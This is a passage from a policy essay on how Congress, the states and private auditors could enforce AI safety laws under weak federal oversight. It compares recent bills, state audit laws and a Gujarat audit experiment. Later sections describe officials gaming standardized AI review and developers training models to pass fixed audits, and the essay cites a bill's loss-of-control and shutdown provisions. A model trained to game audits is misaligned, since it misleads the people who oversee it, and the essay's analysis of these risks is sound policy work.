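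| Set a deadline | A statute | Miss it |
| Override a veto | Two-thirds of both houses | Hold just over one-third of either house |

Congress can stop an agency from spending money more reliably than it can make the agency do work. Since 2014 it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with those state laws could use the ban to stop their prosecutions. Congress could also bar the department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws, and a state could then ask a judge to enforce the ban.

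Congress's control of money does little to fix weak enforcement. Congress can cut the budget of an agency that ignores a statute, but the agency would then have even fewer investigators.

### Money that Congress appropriated and the president withheld

Impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Congress restricted it in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars. Under the act, a president can ask Congress to cancel funds and can hold them for 45 days of congressional session while it decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money.

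Trump has used this procedure as Congress intended and also in a way that avoids a vote. In July 2025 Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. In late August he asked it to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire when the fiscal year ended on September 30, before the 45 days ran out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, considers this maneuver, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. Aid groups sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but the Supreme Court suspended that order on September 26. Its preliminary view was that the 1974 act probably barred the groups from suing.

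If that view holds, the GAO may be the only body that can sue to enforce the act. In 2025 it found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for electric-vehicle chargers, libraries, Head Start preschools and medical research. It did not sue that year, and it had previously sued under the act only once, in 1975.

Trump and his budget director, Russell Vought, argue that the 1974 act is unconstitutional and that an appropriation sets a maximum rather than an amount the president must spend. Presidents have declined to spend some appropriated money since Jefferson's time. The Supreme Court ruled against Nixon in *Train v. City of New York* (1975), but it relied on the wording of a clean-water statute, so the constitutional question is still open.

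The maneuver could work against an AI agency too. Suppose Congress gives an agency $100 million for one fiscal year, and it has spent $60 million by late August. If the president then asks Congress to cancel the rest, the agency could lose 40 percent of its budget without a vote.

The most obvious agency to watch is the AI center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The center tests advanced models but cannot penalize anyone. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. Its first director left in February 2025, and NIST dismissed dozens of recently hired employees soon afterward.

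The Trump administration has renamed the center twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Lawmakers will probably ask how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Congress had given the center little money before Trump returned, so impoundment does not explain its small size.

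### Watchdogs, subpoenas and deadlines

Congress relies on inspectors general to tell it what happens inside agencies. An inspector general could find, for example, that officials had dropped a strong case for political reasons. Trump fired 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could then have given notice and fired them again.

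Presidents can replace inspectors general, and Ronald Reagan removed all of them when he took office in 1981. The rule requiring presidents to notify Congress first is meant to give it time to object. Trump's firings included the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office could have examined whether officials followed their own rules when they designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Congress can also demand information directly, but the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on its own, so recipients are free to ignore its requests. Democratic committee leaders sent hundreds of letters in 2026 requesting records from the administration and private parties, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026).

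A subpoena is legally binding, but Congress has trouble enforcing one against the executive branch. It can refer an official for criminal contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it declined to charge Attorneys General William Barr in 2019 and Merrick Garland in 2024. A civil lawsuit can take longer than an official stays in office. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

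Subpoenas work better against AI companies than against federal officials. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private party, but the law generally does not cover federal officials acting in their official capacity. However, Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Justice Department issued a memo in 2026 stating that Congress may not be entitled to certain presidential communications with private parties. A company could cite the memo to avoid telling Congress what it promised the White House.

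House Republicans often sought companies' communications with the Biden administration, as Morrison Foerster notes, so such demands are not a Democratic invention.

The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees, but acting officials can usually fill a vacant post for at least 210 days. Courts sometimes enforce the limits on temporary appointments. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the prosecutions of former FBI director James Comey and New York Attorney General Letitia James because the prosecutor who obtained the indictments held her post unlawfully. An AI company could raise the same objection if an improperly appointed official brought a case against it.

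A legal deadline gives officials less room to delay, but it does not guarantee that they will act. In November 2025 Congress gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after a 427–1 vote in the House. The department released only some of the files by the deadline and more than 3 million further pages six weeks later. The law set no penalty for missing the deadline. It still achieved far more than Congress's limit on delaying the TikTok ban, partly because members of both parties kept demanding the files.

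### Who would enforce the new AI bills

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The most important proposals for AI safety were a bipartisan draft released in June, a narrower bill based on it, and a bill on shutting down dangerous systems.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft, the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires. The draft would also write NIST's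 AI center into law and give it $100 million, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. That is ten times the maximum Congress allowed it for 2024.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced the frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, the same day in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

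| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Companies earning at least $500 million from systems that used over $100 million of computing |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | $2 million per day; $20 million for violations involving an emergency order |
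| Who can seek penalties | US attorney general and, in some cases, state attorneys general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Homeland Security; the US attorney general can sue if it refers a case |
| State AI laws | Blocks those on model development for three years | Blocks new duties in three areas, with no stated end date | Does not preempt them |

The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defends shared enforcement by saying that it means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." That goal is sensible, and shared enforcement gives the June draft an advantage over a law that only federal officials can enforce.

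Critics focused on what states would lose. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. The federal duties would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If the draft became law in early 2027, states could not write their own rules for AI development until early 2030. Federal officials who disliked the duties could leave them unenforced for most of that time, although state attorneys general could still bring some cases.

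The FRONTIER Act also provides for several enforcers, but its text makes them depend on federal officials. A state attorney general could sue only after opting in under regulations written by a new under secretary of commerce. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists three sets of rules that the under secretary must write within 180 days, but the opt-in rules are not among them. If the opt-in rules were never written, states might have no way to opt in. The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary, so the Senate could not block the choice.

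The largest developers would also have to hire outside organizations to assess whether those developers adequately control catastrophic risks. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), that duty begins one year after the under secretary licenses the first organization able to do the work. The under secretary could therefore postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing no one.

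A federal lawsuit could stop a state's case as well. If the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case is put on hold until the federal one ends. It can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. Suppose California sues a developer over a single violation that lasted 100 days, for which the maximum penalty is

100 × $1 million = $100 million.

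The US attorney general could then file a federal case over the same violation and settle it for $1 million. If the settlement counted as a binding resolution, California could recover nothing for that violation.

Coordinating state and federal cases makes sense because a company should not have to defend itself twice over the same conduct. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from filing new suits while a federal case is pending, as the federal law on children's online privacy already does, but it would also freeze suits that states had already filed.

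The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An outside assessor who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act. According to Trahan's summary, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The sponsors probably wanted to prevent agencies from issuing conflicting orders, but if the secretary refused to act, nobody else in the federal government could.

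The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) relies even more heavily on one official. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would write rules requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. The secretary could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The act gives states and injured people no right to sue. If the secretary wrote no rules and issued no orders, the act would require almost nothing of companies. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent cuts have weakened CISA.

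A secretary could also use the power against a disfavored company. The bill's definition of a loss of control covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could include fairly ordinary malfunctions. The company could ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. It could also ask the secretary to reconsider, but that request would not suspend the order. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, which might discourage misuse, but would not have to report a decision not to issue one.

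### What changes in January 2027

Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in WilmerHale's count, with ten House races and one Senate race apparently undecided. Those majorities are large enough to issue subpoenas and reject nominees without Republican help. To end a filibuster, the Senate procedure that lets a minority block most bills, they would need 60 votes and therefore five Republicans. To override a veto if every member voted, they would need

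290 − 256 = 34 House Republicans and 67 − 55 = 12 Senate Republicans.

Congress has overridden only about 4 percent of presidential vetoes. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's veto of a bill to help finish a water pipeline in Colorado, even though the bill had passed both chambers without a roll-call vote. Republicans may be more willing to defy him after their losses in November, but the pipeline vote shows that support for a bill can disappear quickly once he opposes it.

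Investigations will change fastest. WilmerHale expects Democrats to examine the Commerce Department's approval of AI chip exports, the Pentagon's relationships with AI developers, and how companies test their models. It also expects questions about companies' donations to Trump's White House ballroom project. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on November 23 the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

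Some of the oversight work done by congressional committees could partly replace federal enforcement. Committees look for gaps they think regulators have left in enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *What Companies Need to Know to Prepare for the Next Congress* (2026). They cannot fine a company, but they can publish documents that a state attorney general or an injured person can then use in court. In the deterrence formula, this raises the chance that a violation comes to light. If hearings doubled that chance and a state was willing to sue, the expected penalty would also double, but it would stay at zero if only a federal official could sue and that official refused.

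Investigations could also become partisan. A committee controlled by Democrats has more reason to examine companies close to Trump than companies that donated to Democrats. WilmerHale's *After the Election* (2026) warns that companies may face overlapping demands from several House and Senate committees.

New legislation is harder to predict. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the bill will require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He also thinks Trump might sign it, because the election hurt his advisers' credibility and AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation.

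The first part of that forecast is plausible, since Democrats would need only a few Senate Republicans. The second part is much more speculative. Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements in June, and Trump's order that month ruled out mandatory approvals. Democrats could attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto, although he would then have more bargaining power over the text.

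Even if Trump signed a new AI law, officials who answer to him would enforce it at the federal level until January 2029, because under *Slaughter* Congress cannot use an ordinary statute to protect them from dismissal. Trump signed the law requiring the release of the Epstein files, but his Justice Department missed the law's deadline.

### Political spending by AI companies

Even if Congress keeps all its powers, it may not use them because its members want campaign money or fear opponents who have it. The influence of money has a different cause from presidential overreach, and most of it is legal. Since 2010, court rulings have allowed companies and rich individuals to give unlimited amounts to super PACs, groups that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them.

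Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates it considers pro-AI, had raised more than $50 million by the first primaries of 2026, Transformer reported. On the other side of the debate, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a fundraising network that favors AI safety rules, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

Lobbying costs much less than elections. In one quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Nvidia's spending rose from $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier, while the US government was deciding which of its chips it could sell to China.

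The industry's election spending seems to have achieved little. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered in November, in South Carolina, according to Hashim. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reported the technology writer Casey Newton's conclusion that Elon Musk and the super PACs backing the industry gained little from spending almost $500 million. Voters also approved bans or restrictions on data centers in at least 38 places.

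Those results are good evidence that money could not overcome a national swing against Republicans. They are weaker evidence about money's influence on Congress, because a super PAC can discourage a member from supporting a bill without running an advertisement. Fear of the industry may be one reason the House left 11 AI bills waiting, but the dispute over state laws and the short election-year calendar may also have contributed. Hashim expects members to be less afraid of the industry after November. Votes in the new Congress on binding duties for AI companies will test that prediction, because the companies can still spend heavily in 2028.

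## Designing AI rules that survive weak institutions

Lawmakers cannot force a president to enforce an AI law, but they can write the law so that one official's refusal does not stop it. The TikTok ban had a single enforcer, the US attorney general, so the president could suspend it with one instruction. Six design choices make a rule less dependent on any one institution:

| Design choice | Failure it guards against | Main cost |
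|---|---|---|
| Several enforcers | One official refuses to act | A company may have to defend the same conduct several times |
| Private right of action | Every official refuses to act | Weak lawsuits, and damages out of proportion to the harm |
| Duties that apply without an agency decision | An agency never writes the rules or issues the licenses | Only the legislature can update the duties |
| Public disclosure | Officials have evidence and ignore it | Exposure of trade secrets or security weaknesses |
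| Whistleblower protection | A company hides a violation | Mistaken reports and leaks |
| Third-party audits | Officials lack expertise or let politics decide the result | Fees, and auditors who try to please whoever pays them |

### Several enforcers and the courts they share

Suppose a federal agency, a state attorney general and private plaintiffs each have an independent 40 percent chance of suing over a violation. The probability that at least one of them sues is

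1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 78.4 percent.

If the federal agency stops enforcing the rule, the probability falls to 64 percent.

But a lawsuit achieves little unless a court decides it fairly and the company obeys the ruling. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of that. If all three enforcers use the same courts, a failure there blocks all of them, and the probability of a penalty is 50 percent of 78.4 percent, or 39.2 percent. If each enforcer uses a separate court system with its own 50 percent chance of working, each has a 20 percent chance of winning a penalty, and the probability that at least one does is 48.8 percent.

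| Chance that a court system works | Penalty if all three share one system | Penalty if each uses a separate system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 39.2% | 48.8% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 11.5% |

Adding enforcers cannot solve this problem if they all rely on the same courts. With ten enforcers, someone would almost certainly sue, but if the courts worked only half the time, the probability of a penalty would still be just under 50 percent. An enforcer who can use a different court system therefore adds more protection than another who uses the same courts. State attorneys general provide some of that separation when they sue in state courts.

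California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on frontier AI, so a developer that breaks its safety commitments could face three attorneys general in three state court systems. A developer could not easily avoid all three states, which Illinois lawmakers estimate make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). But the three enforcers are not fully independent of one another. All three states have elected only Democratic attorneys general for more than 20 years, so a change in that party's view of AI could affect them together.

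Only the attorney general can enforce the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026). These limits spare businesses from duplicate cases and punishment for honest mistakes, but public enforcement stops if the attorney general loses interest.

### Rules that work without an official's permission

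Two state laws on biometric data, such as scans of faces and fingerprints, show how much a private right of action can matter. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that let individuals sue, while only the attorney general could enforce the law Texas passed in 2009. Facebook users in Illinois sued over face recognition in 2015 and later won a $650 million settlement. Texas did not bring its first case under its law until 2022, when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over similar conduct. Meta settled for $1.4 billion, so a single enforcer can be powerful once it acts. But for more than a decade, companies had little reason to fear the Texas law.

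The Illinois law also shows how large the damages from private lawsuits can become. In 2023 the state's highest court held that a company could violate the law each time it scanned the same person's fingerprint. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery. An AI law could avoid this problem by capping damages from the start, or by letting individuals seek an injunction and their legal fees but not large fixed damages.

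Whether people can use a private right to sue also depends on the court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in federal court must show concrete harm, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. State courts can require less: Illinois's highest court ruled in 2019 that people could sue under the state's biometric law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. A state could therefore let residents enforce an AI disclosure rule in its own courts even when they could not sue in federal court.

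Lawmakers can also write a duty and its start date into the statute, as they did with the TikTok ban, so that the duty begins without an agency having to act first. But detailed statutes become outdated quickly. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which both California and Illinois use, won't cover dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power. A good compromise is a default rule that takes effect on a fixed date unless the agency replaces it with a better one.

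Public disclosure gives outsiders the evidence they need to act when officials do not. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 only because the company had to publish its framework. But disclosure does not help much with facts that companies or officials are allowed to keep secret, and developers can challenge some disclosure requirements under the First Amendment.

Employees can reveal what a published report leaves out. Illinois's new frontier AI law protects staff who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If one office ignores them, they can go to another. The protection is narrow, though, because someone outside that group, such as an engineer on another team, may notice the problem first.

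Connecticut deals with the risk that courts will act too slowly. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) explains that the attorney general can seek a court order to protect whistleblowers at frontier developers, and that the order stays in force during an appeal, so the company cannot use a long appeal to keep punishing an employee. A mistaken order would also stay in force, so this approach suits retaliation cases better than, say, orders to shut down a model. The order is probably more useful than the civil penalty, which is at most $1,000 per violation.

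### The case for outside auditors after *Slaughter*

Before 2026, supporters of outside auditors mostly argued that government is too slow and pays too little to hire AI experts. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend adds the political argument that private auditors could provide some of the independence that federal commissioners have lost. A bipartisan 2023 proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would have put AI licensing under an independent oversight body, but after *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect that body's independence.

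His argument depends on how often politicians can intervene. A president can call an agency head every day and dismiss one who refuses to cooperate. Officials would deal with a licensed auditor mainly when they granted, reviewed or renewed its license. If the license lasted several years and the government had to follow a formal process to cancel it, an official could not easily punish the auditor for one unwelcome finding.

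Auditors would also give the public a second source of technical evidence. When the government says a model is too dangerous to release, it may rely on secret information, while the developer has an interest in denying the danger. An auditor who has tested the model could help Congress, judges and voters assess both accounts. Wilf-Townsend does not think auditors should replace the government's own national-security reviews.

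His proposal could help enforce rules against politically favored companies as well as protect companies from regulators. He expects a few large developers to gain enough wealth and national prestige to seek political favors. An auditor with a secure position could report violations by a company the president wants to protect.

This is a good argument for adding auditors, but a weaker one for replacing independent agencies with them. Someone still has to license the auditors and act on their findings, and at the federal level that person would probably answer to the president. An official who wanted to disable the system could license only friendly auditors, or none. Wilf-Townsend accepts that complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, and that a badly designed audit system could be worse than a well-run public agency.

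### What went wrong with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on audit design comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants. Researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant was given a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements to catch false readings. In the second year, auditors also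 earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

The reforms made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about one-fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reduction was modest, but the regulator achieved it without changing the pollution limits.

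The experiment tested a package of reforms, so it cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. A second technician can check a smokestack reading by measuring again, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer has controlled the risk of a cyberattack. Even so, the conflict of interest is the same when a developer picks and pays its auditor, and vaguer standards give the auditor more room to be lenient.

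### The Illinois audit law and Connecticut's pilot

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026. The audits start in 2028 and apply to large frontier developers, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines much as SB 53 does. The auditor must check whether the developer has met the law's main duties, including following its own safety framework, and assess the developer's internal controls.

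The developer hires and pays the auditor. The law bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the law has no provision on removing auditors, so a developer that dislikes a report can apparently hire someone else the next year. The auditor's future income therefore still depends on the developer, which creates pressure to write a favorable report.

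The law gives the auditor access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The redactions can cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not automatically give state officials the full report, so they may need a subpoena to see what the developer removed.

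Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these provisions, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law creates no private right of action. Illinois has therefore added an independent source of evidence but kept a single enforcer. The state also charges the largest developers for the cost of running the program, which makes it less dependent on general state funds.

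The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organizations to verify that AI models meet standards for preventing harm. Each organization proposes which risks it will examine, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure the results.

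Developers have a legal incentive to take part. If someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by a verified model, the developer can use the verification as evidence, as long as it covers the kind of harm at issue. The developer loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. It also cannot use the verification in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, so a friendly verifier cannot shield a company from public enforcement.

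The table compares both laws with the reformed system in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat reforms | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | Random assignment | The developer | The state approves organizations; developers seek verification from them |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer | The act does not say |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Technicians who repeat some measurements | No dedicated body | The department, using shared data and annual reports |
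| Who can remove the auditor | Not the plant | Apparently the developer, by not rehiring it | The commissioner, by suspending or revoking approval |

Connecticut's verifiers are more exposed to pressure from the government than Illinois's auditors, who are more exposed to pressure from the companies. Connecticut's commissioner can revoke an organization's approval after finding that its participation "would not be in the public interest." That lets the state remove a bad verifier quickly, but a future commissioner could also use it against one whose findings were politically awkward. Requiring the commissioner to give written reasons, and giving the verifier a right to a prompt appeal, would reduce that risk.

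Illinois could correct the larger flaw without creating a new agency. Developers could pay into a common fund for audits, and the state could assign auditors by lottery from an approved list. The state would also need a second auditor to repeat some of the work. Random assignment works less well when few organizations have the necessary skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and it recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

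*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by their independence from the company. An auditor paid by the company, the arrangement Illinois chose, ranks below one whom another party appoints and pays. The paper also examines technical dependence between AI systems when one audits the other. They may share blind spots if both use the same underlying model.

Suppose the developer's checks and the auditor's checks each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 1 percent of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to

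(0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5 percent.

An auditor can therefore be legally and financially independent and still add much less protection than it seems to.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

Congress could try to strengthen auditors by letting them block a dangerous model themselves. That would be legally risky under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's ability to give public power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, acting with miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that the law gave some companies power over their competitors.

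Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. The Court used similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), allowing a private nonprofit to calculate how much money a federal telephone subsidy needs because the FCC makes the final decision.

The boundary is less clear when a private body enforces rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate safety in horse racing under the FTC's supervision. One federal appeals court held in 2024 that the authority had too much power to investigate and punish people without the FTC's control. Two others upheld the system, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the issue. Wilf-Townsend sees signs that the justices may revive the doctrine.

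An auditor who only gathers evidence and publishes a report should be fairly safe from this challenge. The Illinois law gives auditors only that role. The federal limits on delegation also do not directly apply to states, although state constitutions and the right to due process can impose similar ones. A federal law that banned any model without a private auditor's approval would be much more vulnerable. Congress could reduce the legal risk by giving a federal official the final say, but that would restore the dependence on the president that the auditors were supposed to reduce.

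A law could get around this problem by attaching consequences to an auditor's report without giving the auditor power to punish. For instance, it could require a developer to publish any serious finding at once and let state attorneys general sue if the developer did not fix what the auditor found within 60 days. The auditor would supply the facts, and a court would decide whether the developer had broken the law.

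### When a later government inherits the system

Good compliance systems can also create risks. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) considers a government that uses AI to help make official decisions and then comes under a leader who wants to escape legal limits. Agencies adopt standard tests, written records and fixed thresholds to make AI decisions defensible, and these procedures make obvious abuse easier to detect. But officials can also submit many versions of a decision, see which ones pass, and learn how to do something harmful while appearing to follow the rules.

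Peterson calls the boundary between decisions that pass and decisions that trigger further review the "alignment surface." In the simplest version of his model, the probability that such a leader finds at least one harmful action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter is

p = 1 − e^−(a + b × x × s)

where a is the risk that exists without a standardized system, b is how easily insiders can exploit the system, x is the share of official decisions that go through it, and s is how standardized it is, from 0 to 1. The values of x and s multiply each other because a trick that works under one standard procedure becomes more useful as more decisions follow that procedure.

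Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 1. If 20 percent of decisions go through a system with a standardization score of 0.5, the probability is 18 percent. If 80 percent go through one with a score of 0.9, it rises to 56 percent. Safeguards that halve b would lower it to 37 percent. These values are illustrative, and Peterson does not estimate them from real governments.

He also finds that standardization can help at first and later do harm. Early record-keeping stops many blatant violations. Once officials have good records, further standardization stops fewer violations but may still make the system easier to exploit. Temporary pressure to save money can make this worse, because a later government may keep most of the system after the pressure has passed.

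Peterson suggests limiting how many versions officials can test, separating the people who evaluate decisions from those who carry them out, and reversing abuses faster. He does not recommend less auditing. Human staff are also a safeguard, because they can refuse an order or report it.

His model concerns the government's own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about rules for AI companies, but similar problems could arise there. A company that knows every question in a fixed audit could train its model to pass without making it safer. A hostile administration could also search detailed rules for a technical violation by a company it dislikes. Auditors could make the rules harder to game by varying some tests each year and keeping them secret until they run them. The government could still publish the general standard in advance so that companies know what the law requires.

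### Rules that outlast elections, and regulators with too much power

All these designs face a democratic objection because they protect rules from voters as well as from presidents. Voters who elect a president who promised lighter AI regulation may reasonably expect enforcement to change. An unelected auditor with a ten-year license would stay in place through at least two presidential elections. Caputo cites the conventional view that insulating officials from politics can improve expert decisions but makes officials less responsive to majorities.

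Supporters can answer that voters elected the legislature that wrote the rule and can elect another to repeal it. That answer is stronger in a state with regular legislative majorities than in Congress, where a minority of senators or a presidential veto can preserve a law most people no longer want. These obstacles would also protect a bad law, such as one that gave AI companies broad immunity. Expiry dates and scheduled reviews are a sensible response. Connecticut requires an evaluation of its pilot by the end of 2028, more than two years before the program ends.

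A regulator strong enough to control dangerous AI could also be dangerous in the hands of an unchecked president. If every advanced model needed a federal license, officials could withhold one from a company that criticized them. According to Wilf-Townsend, the Commerce Department's June order on foreign access to two Anthropic models in practice forced the company to shut off all access to them. A company facing such an order has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with officials.

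The strength of this concern depends on how quickly someone can stop an abuse. Suppose a licensing power prevents an average of $1 billion in harm a year, and there is a 40 percent chance each year that officials misuse it:

| | Courts stop the misuse quickly | Courts do not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if officials misuse the power | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected damage (40% chance) | $400 million | $2 billion |
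| Net effect of the power | $600 million gain | $1 billion loss |

These figures are illustrative and leave out harms that are hard to quantify, such as lost political freedom. But they show why someone who supports a strong AI regulator under reliable courts could reasonably oppose the same regulator under weak ones. Giving a regulator too little power can also be a mistake. If an uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, a government that can only demand reports may learn of the danger but be unable to stop it.

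Lawmakers can treat mild and severe powers differently. An official can do only limited damage by abusing a requirement to publish test results, so a statute can let several officials enforce it. A power to shut down a model needs tighter limits, such as a published danger threshold that applies to every developer. The statute could also make each shutdown order expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it. The government would then have to present its evidence promptly, and the company would not have to spend months in court to end an unjustified order. A judge without technical training might still defer to officials, so the statute could require a report from an auditor chosen by lottery.
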